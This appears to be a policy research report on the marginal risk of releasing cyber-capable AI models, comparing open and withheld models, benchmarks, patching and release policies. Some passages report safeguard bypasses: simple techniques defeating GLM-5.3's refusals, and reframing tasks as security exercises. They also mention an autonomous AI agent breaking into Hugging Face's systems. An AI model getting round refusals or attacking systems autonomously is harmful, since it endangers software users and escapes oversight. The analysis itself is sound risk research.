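Open-weight models still looked well behind in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where it achieved full control on none of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the best models. Kimi K3 completed the simulated corporate attack that GPT-5.5 had solved, but only in one of ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had also solved it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

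GLM-5.3 closed much of this gap a month later. On ExploitBench it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent), against 56 (13.7 percent) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size even if every attempt were independent, so the two models are about equal on this measure.

The comparison with Mythos 5 is less clear. Reporting for Reuters in August, Baptista and Chen gave Z.ai's own figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of identifying and confirming flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. The CyberGym result shows little, because Epoch AI had already judged that test essentially saturated. The ExploitBench gap is more informative. It is consistent with the near tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on working exploits, since Mythos 5 is a later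 and somewhat stronger model than Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted from August, that is January or February, before the April version of Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading models did better. GLM-5.3 may therefore be a good substitute for a held-back model in writing an exploit, but a poorer one in carrying out a whole attack.

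Safeguards also affect whether one model can replace another. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's refusals and succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic and were comparing a competitor's product with their own. But researchers at Epoch AI later met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on a browser, describing the task as a security exercise.

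The time that rivals took to catch up therefore depends on what a substitute has to do:

| What the substitute must do | First model to qualify | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Complete one of AISI's attack simulations and be open to the public | GPT-5.5 | Under 1 |
| Write exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that are easy to bypass | GLM-5.3 | 4.7 |
| Match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's broad index, with open weights | Not GLM-5.3, on Barry's estimate | More than 4.7 |

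The last two rows matter most to a developer worried about criminals, while an ordinary programmer who wants help fixing code will care more about the first row.

### How far behind open models usually are

Evaluators have also measured lags across several models. They find the earlier closed model that a new open model matches, then count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in the institute's tests of models released between January and September 2025.

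The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also measured the same model's general abilities.

| Evaluator and test | Open model | Closed model it matches | Lag |
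|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

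AISI treats its simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks, and a model that stalls on one may lack either hacking skill or long-range planning. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, so the true lag could be a little shorter. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

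Outside cybersecurity, the lag depends even more on how it is measured. CAISI's overall comparison puts GLM-5.2 six months behind. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes the same model as rivalling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when working as an agent, which would make the lag two months or less. On a test of writing business documents, GLM-5.2 came third overall, with a rating of 1,266 against 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Fable 5. If the ratings work as they do in chess, it would win about 37 percent of comparisons with Opus 4.8 but only 14 percent with Fable 5. A developer that withholds a model over its biological knowledge, for example, cannot use any of these figures to estimate how soon rivals will catch up, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

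These lags are also a poor guide to how soon rivals will match a model that makes a sudden jump. By July the open models had caught up with Opus 4.6, which could hardly write an exploit. AISI therefore cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether they would repeat the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The July figures support two reasonable but very different forecasts of when an open model will match Mythos Preview. Adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April suggests a match between August and November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. If other closed models reach its level only when the trend does, in November, and open models follow 4 to 7 months later, the match would come between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3's count of working exploits fits the first forecast, but its place on Epoch AI's index does not rule out the second.

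A single case gives little information about the arrival rate. One arrival after 4.7 months implies a rate of about 0.21 per month, close to that of the five-month rival in the earlier examples. But if the rate is constant, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean arrival time runs from 1.3 months to more than 15 years. Including the GPT-2 copy, which took 6.2 months, narrows the interval to between 2 and 45 months, assuming the same rate applied in 2019 and 2026. The evaluators' lags are based on more models, but those models come from the same few open developers and, in AISI's case, were measured on the same test suite.

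### What the delay achieved

Anthropic reported that partners had found ten thousand serious flaws in their own software by late May. It also reported the results of running Mythos Preview on over 1,000 open-source projects. These figures show how much work remains to repair flaws after they are found.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
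| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, and its count probably missed some that maintainers had made without announcing them. But the number was also low because there were too few people to do the work. Several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

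By convention, people who discover a flaw keep it private for up to 90 days to allow time for a fix. A flaw found after about 30 May could still have been within that period when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The first weeks of the delay were therefore the most useful for fixes on this schedule, although companies fixing their own code can move faster. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

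It is unclear how much of this depended on the withheld model. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. It points out that spending also rose sharply, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If partners had instead run an older model on four times as much code, and the number of flaws it found had risen in proportion, the increase would have been about as large.

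Other evidence suggests that earlier tools could have done part of Mythos Preview's work. The security start-up Aisle claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate the model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

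Curl is a hard test, however, because other scanners had already searched its code, and most software has had far less attention. Epoch AI also concludes that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. If fixes are limited by maintainers' time, a tool that finds the same flaws but halves the time needed to check them could double the number that get fixed.

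If extra spending explains most of the discoveries, the withheld model contributed less to them, but the delay may still have been useful. Repairing a flaw before attackers have a powerful model protects people who would be exposed if the repair came later, whichever tool found the flaw. The spending would weaken the case for the delay only if defenders would have made the same repairs just as early after an open release in April. Some would surely have tried, but they would have been competing with attackers using the same model.

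Fixing a flaw can also expose it, because developers often publish the fix in their source code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built web pages that could steal files from anyone who visited them, and it defeated all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although preparing the experiments cost more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

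The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Firefox was among the first programs to benefit from Mythos Preview, but six months later it still contained a flaw that an open model could exploit. Its users were therefore less safe than one would infer from the number of flaws fixed.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay prevented a disaster. In early autumn Lambert wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked as open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In Lambert's view, a leak would only have sped up an existing rise in cyberattacks. The main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered as capable as Mythos Preview, had been available for over a month with little visible effect.

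A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, including flaws in the software-development platform GitLab, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. The October wave is ambiguous evidence, because a published vulnerability may mean that a defender found it first. Lambert also notes that the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month came in an industry with a long history of hacks.

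The argument from GLM-5.3 has a weakness regardless of October's events. Its weights came out after defenders had been repairing software for almost five months, whereas a leak in April would have given them no such time. September could have been quiet because these models do little harm, or because the repairs prevented serious harm that the models would have done in April.

Some invented numbers show how little we can conclude from a quiet month. Suppose three explanations are equally likely: an open release would have done little harm even in April; it would have done serious harm in April, but repairs had removed most of the danger by September; or it was still seriously dangerous in September. Suppose the chances of a quiet month are 90, 70 and 20 percent respectively. After a quiet month, the explanations have probabilities of 50, 39 and 11 percent. The month is good evidence against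 the third explanation, but it only slightly favors the first over the second, so it remains unclear whether the delay mattered.

GLM-5.3 may also be weaker than Mythos Preview, as Barry's estimate suggests, or attackers may need more than a month to put a new tool to use. Too many other things changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the restriction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic released a safeguarded model, the US government limited access to that model, and companies spent far more on security.

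Lambert's hypothetical also differs from the choice Anthropic faced, which was between waiting and a hosted release with the safeguards it had in April. A hosted release would probably have done less harm than a leak of the weights, so the delay prevented less harm than a comparison with a leak suggests. A hosted release would also have given many more defenders access two months earlier.

Lawfare argues that it is impossible to keep dangerous models from bad actors, and urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. A delay could still be valuable, because this preparation takes time.

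Researchers could still measure part of the benefit of the delay. They could run GLM-5.3 on the versions of important programs in use on 7 April and on those in use when its weights were released, then count the flaws it can exploit only in the earlier versions. This would show how much of the danger had been removed before this particular substitute became available. Some of those flaws would have been fixed anyway, so the count alone would not show how many repairs resulted from the delay. Comparing the 50 original partners with the 150 that joined in June might help with that, though Anthropic did not choose either group at random.

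## How much harm a second release adds

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, attackers gained part of what Anthropic had been withholding, so releasing Mythos Preview after that would have added less harm than releasing it in April. How much less depends on the marginal share of harm, h, whose value the earlier calculations assumed. In the running example, waiting is still worthwhile after a rival's release only if h is more than 60 percent of the marginal share of benefit.

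Developers have good reason to expect a low h. If an attacker already has an equally capable model, withholding another stops very little and deprives honest customers of it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions a parallel in virus research, where one more laboratory may add fairly little risk if several already work with the same virus, but work on a new pathogen adds a new danger.

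A release may reduce harm, making h negative, if the developer's model has better safeguards than the rival's and draws users away from it.

A simple formula covers all these cases. Let f be the fraction of the new model's use that replaces use of the rival's model. Let g be the harm that the rival's model does per use, as a multiple of the new model's. For each unit of harm that the new model does, its release prevents f × g units of harm by the rival's, so

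h = 1 − f × g.

| Use that replaces use of the rival's model (f) | Rival's harm per use, relative to the new model's (g) | Marginal share of harm (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 2 | −0.2 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 |

A model that is twice as safe as its rival reduces total harm only if more than half of its use replaces use of the rival's. If only a fifth does, it must be more than five times as safe. This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to use and that nobody combines the two models, and it ignores any change in the rival's behaviour.

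### The origin of marginal risk analysis

The method of judging AI models by their marginal risk comes from a debate about open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk open models add to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. They proposed that an analyst should

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
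2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven earlier misuse studies checked against this list were incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, although that did not make the studies wrong.

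Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and someone with no expertise could then run the adapted model on a phone.

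An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within a couple of years. The finding about software flaws rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using those tools to improve their security, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption had become doubtful by August 2026, because anyone could then download a model that wrote exploits about as often as Mythos Preview.

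Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh added risks against added benefits or account for what the public loses if a developer withholds a model. It also covers only known kinds of misuse.

### Choosing what to compare with

Williams and colleagues list four baselines that a company might use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the competitor baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the inconsistent choice of baselines as an unsolved problem in the field.

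The choice of baseline can change the estimate of added harm several-fold. In the earlier extortion example, criminals cost their victims 100 a year without AI and 130 with it. Suppose a rival's model has already caused this increase, and a second, similar model would raise the cost to 135. The increase is 35 compared with the world before either model, but 5 compared with the world after the rival's release.

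*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, has no baseline without AI. The whole risk is therefore new, and it can look small only when compared with the risk from other AI systems.

Other industries rarely justify their safety measures by comparison with competitors. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. That rule tends to raise standards, whereas comparison with the least careful competitor can lower them.

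### What a company has to establish

The GovAI brief is about companies that weaken their safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. A developer that stops delaying a release because of a rival relies on much the same reasoning, which Williams and colleagues divide into three steps.

The company must first determine whether the rival's model has crossed the relevant threshold of dangerous capability. This is hard even for its own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will wrongly treat that model as a substitute for its own. The dispute over whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview shows how easily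 this could happen.

Next, the company must determine whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot always detect them from the model's behaviour. Two companies may also use different techniques to achieve the same protection. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge one another's safeguards, since companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging their own. But some cases are clear. Anthropic's researchers got round GLM-5.3's refusals in most of their attempts, and anyone with the weights could repeat the test.

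Finally, the company must show that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. It has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase and which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without causing one.

If a company has an 80 percent chance of being right at each of the three steps, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51 percent chance of being right at all three. The errors may not be independent, since a company under commercial pressure has a motive to err in the same direction at every step.

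### Skilled attackers

The argument for a low h is most convincing for skilled attackers, because they will look for the best available tool. But even for them, Williams and colleagues doubt three of the conditions the argument depends on.

Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them. Some may not know this, and will use a famous model even if an obscure one is more dangerous. Attackers must also be able to switch to the rival's model easily. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, but moving from a hosted model to open weights can require new hardware and technical work. An attacker who is already using the developer's model may not bother to switch.

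The third condition, which they consider unlikely to hold, is that two models together are no more useful to an attacker than one. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then moving through a network unnoticed. One model succeeds at the first task 80 percent of the time and at the second 20 percent of the time, and the other model's rates are reversed. Either model alone completes the attack 16 percent of the time. An attacker who uses each model for the task it does better succeeds 64 percent of the time. The second release adds 48 percentage points, three times what it would have added if it had come first, so h is 3. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends testing how models interact, and it cites an experiment in which a group of open models outperformed single specialised ones.

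Price and reliability matter too. If a second model does the same work for a tenth of the price, an attacker with a fixed budget can make ten times as many attempts. Kimi K3 completed a simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If Kimi K3 is the only substitute for a model that succeeds six times in ten, and the attacker has only one try before the victim notices, that model's h is 0.83. If the attacker can try ten times, Kimi K3 has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and h falls to about 0.35.

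### Ordinary users and models that act on their own

Accidents are different because they harm people who did not go looking for a dangerous tool, as when a model gives bad medical advice or worsens a user's delusions. Williams and colleagues point out that these harms grow with the number of people exposed. A rival's equally unsafe model reduces h only to the extent that the new model's users would otherwise have used the rival's.

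Weakening safeguards to match a rival can therefore do a good deal of harm. Suppose the rival's model does twice as much harm per user as the developer's, and 60 percent of the developer's users would otherwise have used it. With safeguards, the developer's release reduces total harm by 0.2 per user, as in the table. If the developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its model's harm per user doubles, and the release increases total harm by 0.8 per user. The public is then worse off than if the developer had kept its safeguards or released nothing, even though the developer's model is no worse than the rival's.

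Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model carries a 1 percent chance of disaster from loss of control, and say that two could double it. If the risks are independent, the chance rises to 1.99 percent and h is 0.99, so a rival's reckless release gives a developer almost no excuse for adding its own. Several escaped models might also exchange code or amplify one another's behaviour, which would raise the risk further.

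The marginal share is smaller if each developer's risk is very large. In an example from a reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post that attacks the concept, each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI determines the outcome, and it has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. With two developers, the chance of extinction is 86.4 percent. A third raises it to 89.3 percent, adding less than 3 percentage points because the first two have already made extinction likely.

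Shared causes of harm also reduce h. If half of the 1 percent risk comes from a flaw in technology that every developer uses, a second model adds only about half a percentage point, and h is about 0.5. To rely on this lower value, the developer would need evidence that its rival's model has the same flaw, which would also be a strong reason to try to stop both releases.

A single value of h for a whole model is an average over different kinds of harm. The harm of 100 in the running example might divide as follows, with invented shares:

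| Source of harm | Harm if released first | Marginal share | Harm added if released second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 30 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Accidents to ordinary users | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 0.35 | 35 |

If the marginal share of benefit is 0.5, waiting is still worthwhile if h is above 0.3. A developer that considered only skilled attackers would estimate h at 0.05 and release immediately. Counting everyone gives 0.35, which is just enough to justify finishing the test.

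### Hosted models and open weights

How each company releases its model also affects h. Developers cannot recall open models and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, usually cannot see how people use them.

A hosted release that follows an open one may therefore add little for skilled attackers, who already have a model that nobody monitors. If the open release comes second, it can add most of the harm it would have caused on its own, even when the two models are equally capable, because attackers can remove the safeguards and work unobserved. Kapoor and colleagues caution that the safeguards on hosted models can fail. A provider may also be unable to tell whether a customer searching for flaws intends to repair or exploit them.

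A rival can also withdraw the substitute. Suppose a developer publishes open weights because a rival already offers the same capability as a hosted service, and the rival withdraws its model after three months. If harm builds up evenly over a year, the open model accounts for all the harm in the remaining nine months. Its marginal share for the year is therefore 0.75, rather than the zero the developer expected.

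*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* concludes that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with earlier open releases. It advises setting limits for open models well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it, to leave a safety margin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is more permissive, recommending the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them.

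A weakness of these tiers is that an open model could move from the top tier to the bottom one just because other companies released stronger closed models. If those closed models have effective safeguards, criminals cannot use them as substitutes, and the open model would still add nearly as much harm as before.

### How small increases add up

Total risk can become very large even when each developer estimates its own contribution correctly. If the earlier series of 10 percent increases continues for ten releases instead of five, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10). Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

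A limit on how much each release can increase the risk does little to prevent this, because a developer can take smaller steps. If the limit is 10 percent, a model that raises the risk by 21 percent fails, but two successive models that each raise it by 10 percent pass and produce the same total increase. The total also grows with the number of developers. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each increase the risk by 1 percent a month, which would more than triple it in a year.

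This arithmetic assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 5 percent after each release, ten releases would raise it by 55 percent instead of 159 percent. If they cut it by a little over 9 percent each time, it would not rise at all.

The harm that further releases add also depends on how high the risk was to begin with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose ten releases together multiply the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 2.6. A chance of one in a million would rise to 2.6 in a million, while a chance of 5 percent would rise to 13 percent.

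Harm can occur even when every company's marginal contribution is zero. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four took none. Some courts would nevertheless hold each owner liable. A developer whose h is zero may be right that delaying only its own release would prevent no harm, but that does not make the industry's combined conduct acceptable.

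### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

One remedy is to compare every model with the technology available at the same past date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a past baseline for new biological and chemical weapons, and gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023.

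A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation in the ten-release example, but it would exaggerate how much the last developer could reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 100, it rises to about 236 after nine releases and 259 after ten. The risk after the tenth release is 159 higher than at the start, but withholding that release would lower it by only about 24.

The Frontier Model Forum also objects that a developer keeping to a fixed standard may fall behind competitors that do not, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. These are reasons to update the baseline occasionally, but they do not justify resetting it whenever a competitor releases something dangerous.

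The other remedy is an absolute limit. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. Neither limit depends on how dangerous other companies' aircraft or reactors are.

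A regulator could divide such a limit among AI developers. If it accepted a one in 10,000 chance each year that the industry would cause a catastrophe, it might allow each of ten developers a one in 100,000 chance. American rules for rocket launches once divided risk similarly among hazards, with separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. But estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than estimates for aircraft, and a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to inform decisions but not to determine them.

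Companies object to an absolute limit on total risk because one developer can do little to change the total. If the limit is 100 and other companies have already raised the risk to 150, no decision by one developer can bring it back within the limit. A limit on the risk from a developer's own models avoids this problem, since the developer can always meet it by releasing nothing.

Anthropic also objects to that kind of limit. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's revision, saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach within about two years the level of protection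 that its old limits implied without pausing or slowing down almost as much. Karnofsky also thinks unattainable targets distort a company's assessment of its own risks.

Anthropic is in effect claiming a negative marginal share for a whole company. As with a single model, this claim requires evidence that the company is safer than those that would take its place, by enough to outweigh the risk it adds. Anthropic's safety research could be part of that evidence, but only if other developers use the research or the company's influence makes them more careful.

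In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accept that one company cannot solve the problem alone. They also see a danger in keeping a strict limit with an exception for competitors' behaviour, because a company that wanted to proceed would have an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 instead has the company report both overall and marginal risk. In the ten-release example, such a report would include both the 259 and the 24. However, Anthropic makes both estimates itself, and Williams and Freund note that the policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions.

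## What defenders can do with the time

If a rival releases a perfect substitute, the developer's testing becomes pointless, but the work others did during the delay is not undone. A software flaw they fixed stays fixed, whichever company's model an attacker uses.

Suppose the developer in the running example runs no test, but defenders spend the three months repairing software and remove a fraction r of the harm. Suppose also that attackers do their damage soon after getting the capability, so waiting alone does not reduce it. The repairs save 0.2 × 100 × r = 20r on average. The delay loses 7.5 in benefits, so the value of waiting is 20r − 7.5. The delay is worthwhile if defenders remove more than 37.5 percent of the harm.

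If defenders remove half of it, waiting is worth 2.5, even if a rival is certain to release a perfect substitute on the day the delay ends. If the rival releases halfway through the delay, when defenders have done half of the repairs, waiting is worth 1.25. A rival therefore shortens the time for repairs without making the finished ones useless. How much the time is worth depends on who gets the capability first and how quickly they turn it into protection.

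### The precedent in software security

People who find flaws in software faced a similar choice long before AI. Publishing a flaw warns users but also informs attackers, while keeping it secret gives the vendor time to write a patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who acts in the public interest and decides how long to keep a flaw secret. The vendor then decides when to release the patch.

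A software vendor typically releases a patch later than would be best for society. The coordinator should therefore keep the vulnerability secret for less time, so that the vendor hurries. A longer period of secrecy does not always produce a better patch. The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer should announce when a defender-first window will end, because partners with no deadline have less reason to start.

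Arora and colleagues also considered the case where some users can protect themselves with a work-around before the patch exists. The coordinator can then shorten the period further, but this can increase the total loss, because users with a work-around can leave the others worse off. A defender-first window similarly divides organisations that have the model from those that do not.

Landolt and colleagues argue that the usual 90 days of secrecy protect users only if attackers do not already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers find it, and attackers need a long time to work backwards from the patch to an exploit. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Attackers can search for flaws cheaply, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

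In a later model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) found that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily find new flaws. Secrecy protects users less in that case, because attackers will find something to exploit anyway. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders can no longer rely on knowing about a flaw first. Defenders' remaining head start comes from having a better AI model than the attackers, and the developer of that model controls how long the head start lasts.

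### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction gives defenders a head start only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model faster (at a rate of 0.95 a year) than ordinary defenders do (0.70 a year).

Commey adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, discounting later years at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ gets λ/(λ + ρ) of the access an immediate release would have given it. This share is 73 percent for adversaries and 67 percent for defenders. In Commey's analysis, a restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

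The developer may still be right to restrict the model. After a year of restriction, adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50 percent chance. An immediate release would have given both groups the capability, raising the chance of having it by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. But it would also have given the capability to opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any substitutes. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but each adversary gains five times as much from the capability as a defender does, so a release still helps attackers more.

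Commey next calculates how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before a broad release becomes better than controlled access. Let K be the discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let G be the advantage of controlled access if they could never find a substitute. In fact they find one at rate λ, so they do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of K even under control, and the advantage of control shrinks to

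G − K × λ/(λ + ρ).

Writing θ for G/K, this advantage reaches zero when

λ = ρ × θ/(1 − θ).

Broad release is better if the rate at which adversaries find a substitute is above this threshold. With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries take less than about three years on average. If θ is 0.9, release is better only if they take less than four months. If G is larger than K, control is better however fast they are. This happens when opportunistic misuse, or the harm from being unable to recall the weights, is large enough. If G is negative, release is better even if adversaries never find a substitute. A developer therefore can't justify release only by pointing to a fast adversary, because the comparison also depends on G and K.

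An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can slow defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have their own vetted model as a fallback.

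Not every defender can run an open-weights model either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to own. A security company with access to a hosted model may be more useful to such a hospital than a public download.

### Comparing four release policies

Commey compares controlled access with three ways of releasing an AI's weights. The developer can give selected defenders access first and publish the weights later, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions. Skilled adversaries can remove the safeguards, so in Commey's model the safeguards deter only opportunistic attackers. In the baseline, they prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the AI 13 percent less useful for defence.

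With the baseline numbers, the defender-first window scores −1.07 in Commey's units of welfare, slightly better than immediate release with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and minimally restricted weights score −1.96. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

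The baseline numbers are assumptions, so Commey also varied thirteen inputs together and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations of values. A second calculation used wider ranges for the same inputs.

| Policy | Best in the main ranges | Best in the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
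| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

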